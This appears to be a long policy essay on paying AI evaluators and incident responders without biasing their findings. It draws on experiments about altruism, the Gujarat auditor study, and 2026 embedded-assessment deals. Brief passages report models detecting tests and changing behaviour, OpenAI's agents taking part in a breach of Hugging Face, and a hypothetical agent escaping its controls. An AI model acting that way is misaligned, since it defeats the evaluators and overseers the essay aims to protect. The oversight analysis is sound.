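The result is less damaging to a payment scheme than it sounds, because it requires every equilibrium of the rule to give the right outcome and allows people to rank the options in any order, whereas a scheme with money can assume that everyone prefers paying less. Savva and colleagues also cite more favourable results for cases where altruism is part of people's preferences, including one by Kucuksenel in which more altruism brings the supply of a public good closer to the right amount.

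### Whether people see that honesty is best

All these rules also need participants who understand them. In an early experiment in 1975, Bruce Scherr and Emerson Babb compared Clarke's pricing rule with a rival one by having subjects play against programmed opponents. This is a reasonable way to study how people handle a rule, but programmed opponents give subjects no reason to be generous or spiteful.

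Later experiments with human groups were discouraging. Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac tested the pivotal mechanism in 2000 with groups of five and ten. Only about a tenth of the answers matched the subjects' real valuations. The groups still made the right decision roughly 70% of the time, because many of the errors cancelled out, but that was no better than the expected result of a majority vote.

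Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori found in 2001 that explaining the payoffs helped, but many subjects made mistakes even then. Almost half answered honestly when they had a detailed table of what each answer would earn them, compared with under a fifth of those who had only a description of the rule.

One reason people lie under the pivotal mechanism is that many lies don't reduce their payoff, so they don't learn from experience to avoid them. Timothy Cason and colleagues tested this explanation in 2006 by comparing the mechanism with a related rule under which lying usually reduces the liar's payoff. Subjects gave the best answer about half the time under the pivotal mechanism and about four-fifths of the time under the other rule.

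These results make it harder to detect altruism in people's answers. A subject who overstates may want to help someone or may not have understood the rule. To tell which, an experiment has to also ask the same people questions in which social motives can't matter.

### Measuring concern for others in a vote

*Social Preferences and Voting* reports an experiment with 276 students from business and economics courses. Each student stated the most they would pay for a programme that was worth a known amount to each member of their group. The experimenters then drew a price at random between $0 and $9.99. If most of the group had offered at least that much, everyone paid the price and received their amount. Otherwise nobody paid or received anything.

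A selfish student does best by stating the programme's value to them, because their answer can affect only whether the group accepts the price, not the price itself. Half the students answered questions about paying and half about accepting compensation, and both halves considered gains and losses.

When students decided alone, or everyone in the group had the same value, the average answer was statistically indistinguishable from the true value in 39 of 40 cases, so the students apparently understood the rule. When values differed, the answers were closer together than the true values. In the questions about paying for a gain, students who would receive $2 while the others received $5 and $8 offered $2.64 on average, and those who would receive $8 offered $7.78.

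The experimenters compared several explanations, including a dislike of inequality and special concern for the worst-off member. A simple concern for the group's total gain fitted best. For someone with altruism weight w in a group of n, the best answer is

(own value + w × sum of the others' values) / (1 + w × (n − 1)).

The estimated weight was 0.057 for students asked to pay and 0.084 for those asked to accept compensation. The first is close to the 5% that Tullock suggested for people in general. With a weight of 0.057 and a group of three, a dollar more for the student raises the offer by about 90 cents, and a dollar more for one other member raises it by about 5 cents.

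Voters' concern for others was small, but it prevented 18–19% of the wrong decisions that selfish voting would have produced in groups with values of $1, $5 and $6, or $4, $5 and $9.

The pattern was similar among a further 174 students who voted yes or no at fixed prices. When asked to pay $2.50 for something worth $2 to them, 18.6% voted yes if others would gain more, compared with 5.7% if it was worth $2 to everyone. The difference suggests that most of the yes votes in the first case came from concern for others and a smaller share from error.

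According to the formula, even slight concern for others matters more in a large group. If 100 other members value the programme at $5 on average, a person who values it at $2 and whose concern for others has a weight of 0.057 should offer about $4.55. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment used groups of three.

In the random-price vote, a student could affect the others only by changing the group's decision, whereas under the pivotal mechanism B can reduce A's extra charge without changing the decision. The experiment therefore gives a plausible estimate of how altruistic people are toward strangers, but it doesn't test the kind of lie that most threatens the pivotal mechanism. It also estimates one average weight for everybody, so it could miss a few very generous or hostile students.

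### Ordinary and robust rules compared

In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) tested an "externality-free" rule for trade between a buyer and a seller, under which neither side's answer can change the other's payoff if the other is honest. They compared it with a rule that would maximise the seller's profit if everyone were selfish. Subjects knew one another's values, so uncertainty and attitudes to risk couldn't explain their lies.

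Under the ordinary rule, a noticeable share of buyers with high valuations understated them. These buyers could hurt the seller, who was getting the larger part of the gains, at almost no cost to themselves. Lies were much rarer in the other situations. The lying disappeared under the externality-free rule.

The ordinary rule still earned the seller more. Protecting against social motives lowers the profit from every honest trade, and too few buyers lied for the protection to make up for that loss. Suppose an ordinary rule yields 10 when participants are honest and 4 when they lie, while a robust rule always yields 8. The robust rule is better only if more than a third of participants would lie under the ordinary one.

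Bierbrauer and colleagues then designed a third rule that removed the externality only where buyers had lied. In theory this costs the seller nothing when everyone is selfish, and in the laboratory it performed significantly better than the ordinary rule. A funder could likewise run a trial, then change the payments only in the situations where participants misreported. But it would need enough trials to find those situations, and developers might behave differently if they knew their answers would shape the final rule.

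Full protection did better in a second comparison, which tested income taxes. One tax used each person's report to adjust what others paid. In theory it redistributes more than an ordinary income tax can, but subjects deviated from the intended answers. An ordinary tax, under which a person's bill depends only on their own income, controlled behaviour well and produced more total welfare.

The same distinction applies to levies on developers. If the law fixes the total levy instead of the rate, one developer can raise another's bill by reporting less computation. Developers that dislike one another then have a reason to underreport beyond saving money, so a regulator that fixes the total might need to spend more on checking reports.

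### When payment weakens the motive

Payment may change participants' altruism, which the schemes so far treat as fixed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late arrivals there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have come to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

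In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About 51% said yes. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about 25%. The offer might have made the site seem more dangerous, although few respondents said that it did. People may also find it easier to refuse money in an interview than when they can actually have it.

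Evidence from blood donation is mixed. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered some people about $7 to take the health examination that donors need. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered the money, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. There was no significant effect among men. But a 2013 review of field studies of real donations, by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, found that 18 of the 19 incentives examined had increased giving. Payment therefore doesn't always drive out moral motives, and the larger body of field evidence suggests that rewards for giving blood usually work.

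Samuel Bowles and Sung-Ha Hwang showed in 2008 that when payments weaken social motives, a planner should sometimes pay less, and sometimes more, than if those motives were unaffected. Suppose a developer shares 10 incident reports a year out of duty. If payment left that sense of duty unchanged, each $1,000 offered per report would bring in two more reports, so a planner who wants 14 would offer $2,000 per report.

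Now suppose that any payment eliminates six of the dutiful reports. An offer of $2,000 then brings in only 8 reports, fewer than before. The planner has to either offer $5,000 to get 14 or offer nothing. If the number of dutiful reports instead falls gradually, by 1.5 for every $1,000 offered, the planner needs to offer $8,000 to get 14. Each extra report then costs so much that paying nothing may be better.

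This matters for the two-developer scheme, which pays 5 to a developer that states −6. A company that would have supported the facility as a duty might start to see reluctance as something it can be paid for. The payments protect honesty when participants' social motives are fixed, but not when the payments themselves change those motives. The Swedish result suggests that letting participants give their payments to a cause outside the scheme could be an inexpensive precaution, though warm glow from those gifts might affect their answers.

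### From students to companies and governments

Companies can hire advisers to study the payment rule, so they should make fewer mistakes than students who have only just read the instructions. But advice won't stop companies from telling lies that don't reduce their payoff, and advisers may find ways to collude that students would miss.

The size of the altruism weight is much harder to carry over from these experiments to AI developers. A student who gives up 5 cents to bring a stranger a dollar might not give up $500,000 to bring one $10 million, and *Social Preferences and Voting* leaves open the effect of higher stakes. The students were also mostly strangers who would not deal with one another again in the same roles. Leading developers compete for customers and staff, and their executives often know one another, so both friendship and hostility could be stronger among them than in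 any of the experimental groups.

The evidence on payment and duty carries over least well. A parent who arrives late feels embarrassed in front of the teacher, but a company's finance department may never have seen its contribution as a moral matter. A founder who personally backs the facility is more like the parent. The Swiss survey applies more closely to governments, since a minister who accepted money for hosting a risky laboratory would have to defend the payment to residents much like those Frey and Oberholzer-Gee interviewed.

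A small trial with real developers would be more informative than another experiment with students. A foundation could ask five companies to value two similar $500,000 test suites, one under a fixed price that no answer can affect and the other under the pivotal mechanism. If a company's answers rose only when they could lower a friend's charge, or fell only when they could raise a rival's, the foundation would have direct evidence that goodwill or spite was influencing them. Five companies would be too few to estimate precisely the average weight that companies give to others' interests, and a company might behave well in the trial to influence the rule for a $35 million budget. But the trial could still show, before much money was at stake, which lies companies were tempted to tell.

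## Paying evaluators and responders without buying their findings

Whichever rule raises the money, the scheme has to pay evaluators and responders whose findings may displease the funders. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can also replace that evaluator, and both know this before testing begins.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer. It has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs it 40% of $500,000, or $200,000, in expected profit for the next year alone. Suppose also that a second team repeats some of the tests, and that an evaluator caught in a false report loses $2 million in future profit. The second team has to catch more than one false report in ten to make honesty more profitable than lying. But if the evaluator's fee and future appointments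 don't depend on what it finds, criticism costs it nothing, and even rare checks make honesty more profitable.

Evaluators may also be tempted to go easy on a company that buys other services from them. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They want a common fund to choose and pay assessors.

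### The terms of an appointment

Paying evaluators through a fund achieves little if developers still choose their evaluators, because evaluators will compete to be chosen. If the fund chooses, the money may still come from the same developers, but none of them can withhold it from an evaluator it dislikes.

A fee paid only if the evaluator passes the model is a bribe. A bounty for each fault distorts reports in the other direction, since an evaluator that earns $50,000 per fault will find many trivial ones. A fixed fee avoids both problems but gives the evaluator no reason to work hard, so somebody has to check the work.

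A developer can quickly drop a critical assessor whose appointment is short. Longer appointments give assessors more protection but may make them too familiar with the developer, so Koivula and Tlaie would rotate them after a set period, as the UK requires for listed companies' auditors. Each new team then needs time to learn the developer's systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year appointment but only about 6% of a four-year one. A single four-year term that the developer can neither end early nor renew would probably suit this work better than yearly contracts.

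Even a well-chosen, well-paid evaluator can find only what the developer lets it see, and can warn the public only about findings it is allowed to publish.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these terms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years.

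The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that publishes evaluations of development policy. The researchers put 233 of them under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements;
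- in the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. If the limit were 100, a plant that emitted 130 might be reported at 95. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The drop in pollution matters more, because honest reports would do little good if plants ignored them.

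This is unusually strong evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the system changed several terms at once, so the comparison can't show whether a central pool would have worked without repeat measurements, or whether repeat measurements alone would have been enough.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Random assignment works well when there are many firms and many auditors, because an auditor is unlikely to meet the same plant again soon. A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to an estimate in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR published by KPBS. Far fewer can do any particular job. If four evaluators are qualified and a fund draws one at random each year, each can expect to return to the same developer every four years on average, so it has some reason to stay on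 good terms with that developer. For a specialised subject such as virology, only one evaluator might be qualified.

Excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest shrinks the list further. METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A fund could draw individuals instead of organisations, which would give it more names and let it exclude only the people with conflicts. It could also impose a waiting period before evaluators may take jobs with a developer they have examined.

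Repeat checks would also be harder than they are for chimneys, where an inspector can return and measure the same gas. Evaluators don't agree on what counts as a sufficient test of an AI model, and some models now detect tests and change their behaviour. A second team could rerun the same tests on a saved copy of the model and catch an evaluator that had misreported its results. It would have more trouble catching an evaluator that reported accurately but chose easy tests. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might encourage both teams to choose conventional tests.

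Reruns are affordable, at least for routine tests. Repeating a tenth of the routine tests in the illustrative budget would add about $480,000 in computing costs. But reruns also take time, and developers allow little. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that built the virology test, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

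The Gujarat plants also faced a legal limit on pollution. AI developers have few comparable limits, so an honest report could embarrass a developer without changing its behavior. There are too few developers to repeat the experiment on the same scale, but a fund could try assigning evaluators centrally for some tests and leave others as they are.

### What the 2026 agreements provide

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, after Anthropic made the same pledge. The White House accord later that month committed its signatories to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That phrase leaves open who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and whether it may sell the developer anything else.

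Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation didn't address this possible conflict of interest. Accenture's position resembles Arthur Andersen's, though there is no evidence that the relationship has affected Accenture's work.

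On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four assessors differ in how they earn their money. METR takes donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model usage. Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite position in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It says that evaluators deserve fair pay and that, until something better exists, whoever commissions the work should generally pay them market rates. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, and anyone with a financial interest in a developer takes no part in evaluating it.

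Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. AVERI, a research institute that also audits developers, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from six of the companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

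| Evaluator | What it takes from developers | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free model usage and access | Payment, and gifts from frontier companies' employees |
| AVERI | Free usage credits | Cash from frontier companies and their executives |
| Transluce, for this pilot | Computing, devices and workspace | Payment |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Fees that depend on the result; other grants or investments from clients |

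Goodfire is harder to classify as an independent evaluator. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence, but the prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to most evaluators than any fee.

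OpenAI influences the other three mainly through its control over staffing, access and information, rather than through money. It must approve Transluce's staff before they start, and it decides on each request for more access. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has cleared. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), setting its own priorities within the access agreed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than what METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises also appear in the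 assessors' own announcements.

The publication rules protect Apollo more than the access rules do. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing something it learned from an OpenAI employee, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential to the deal.

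Transluce will likewise publish which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap for the public, because a model can cause an incident before its developer releases it. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its pilot report at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the second assessment, which puts pressure on it to soften its findings. Signing both agreements at the start would have removed that pressure.

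Critics focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

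By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge who was right. Apollo was at least free to complain, which an evaluator with one large client might not have done.

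### Free computing and access

Free model usage benefits an evaluator financially, as a cheque does, though it looks harmless by comparison. METR has acknowledged that free usage and access to unreleased models create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

This support can be large. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of free usage for the inquiry into its agents after the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Three specialists each on $300,000 a year would cost $75,000 a month, so the free usage was worth more than their labour unless the inquiry took them more than five months.

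The credits also affected how the investigators worked. They had an initial visit of two days and six days on site in all, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Stan adds that the inquiry used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The two could share blind spots, so a second analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

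A fund can replace credits with cash. If the standby team in the illustrative budget handled four such inquiries a year, buying the usage would cost $1.6 million, or $2 million including administration, which is a fifth of the total. The developer would still sell the usage, but the evaluator would no longer owe it a favour, and the fund could publish the price.

Only a developer can grant access to its unreleased model, so an evaluator that refuses every payment still depends on being invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal requirement. Without a law, a fund could require access in its membership terms. A developer that refused one evaluator would then be breaking an agreement with every other member.

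### Depending on donors

Philanthropic money removes the evaluator's financial reason to please developers, but donors can also stop giving. METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. METR names its supporters but doesn't list how much each gives. CNBC reportedly put funding commitments to METR at $71 million, compared with $13.6 million received in 2024.

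METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $15 million for 2026, or about $5 million for each of three main areas of work. At that rate, $71 million would last almost five years, which is more security than most public evaluators have, but it may run out sooner if salaries keep rising. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that fundraising limits its recruitment to some degree because AI companies pay so much.

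METR has also tightened its rules. Barnes once said it was open to gifts from individual AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. The wording doesn't mention former employees who still own shares, and an employee's gift to a pooled fund might reach METR if the fund's managers chose to send it there. Closing every such gap would cost the field a lot of money, because so much of the expected new funding for AI safety comes from people who became rich at AI companies.

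Donors may also prefer certain results. People who give because they fear a catastrophe might lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding models safe, which would bias reports towards alarm. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a designer who worries about developers' money should worry about this too. Unconditional multi-year grants are the obvious protection. Mixed funding also helps, because a developer, a foundation and a government are unlikely to want the same answer. Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, relies mostly on grants and donations but also has contracts with government agencies and companies, including Google.

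Private donors sometimes pay for work that is a government's responsibility. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI is developing its tests for a group that serves the EU AI Office, which has the legal power to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. A delay in those grants could therefore have weakened the regulator.

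### Paying responders

Responders face the same pressures as evaluators, and they also depend on developers to tell them when something has gone wrong. How responders charge affects whether developers report problems.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped its controls. Outside help would save it $500,000, but telling anyone would cost it $300,000 in legal work and embarrassment. A responder that bills per incident would charge $900,000, the cost of each call in the illustrative budget. Calling would leave the developer $700,000 worse off, so it stays quiet. If the developer has already paid a retainer or contributes to a shared standby pool, the call is free and leaves it $200,000 better off.

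| Arrangement | Effect on reporting | Temptation for the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per incident | Discourages calls, especially about near misses | To declare more incidents, or take longer over them |
| Retainer from one developer | Makes calls free for that developer | To play down failures when renewal is near |
| Shared standby pool | Makes calls free for every contributor | To do as little as possible |

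A pool is also useful when the victim of an incident isn't the developer. Hugging Face needed help because of another company's agents, and a small organisation in its position might have neither a retainer nor $900,000. A pool could help the victim first and recover the cost from the developer later. But careless developers will use it more often while paying no more than careful ones.

Raising a developer's contribution after each report would correct that, but it would also punish reporting. Motorists often pay for small repairs themselves to avoid a higher premium. If a report raised next year's contribution by $250,000, the developer in the example would lose $50,000 by calling and would again stay quiet. The pool could add a heavier charge for concealment. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million charge, silence would cost $200,000 on average, so calling would again be the better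 choice.

These sums change if disclosure leads to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The developer in the example wouldn't call for free help worth $500,000 if it expected a report to cost it $3 million in court.

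One remedy is to divide the work between two teams. A containment team could keep what it learns confidential, except for warnings others need to protect themselves, while a separate team from the pool investigated serious incidents and published its findings. The developer could then ask for help without hiring the team that might later blame it. The developer should agree by contract, before any incident, to give the investigators access to logs and staff and the right to publish, because during a scandal it would have strong reasons to bargain over these terms.
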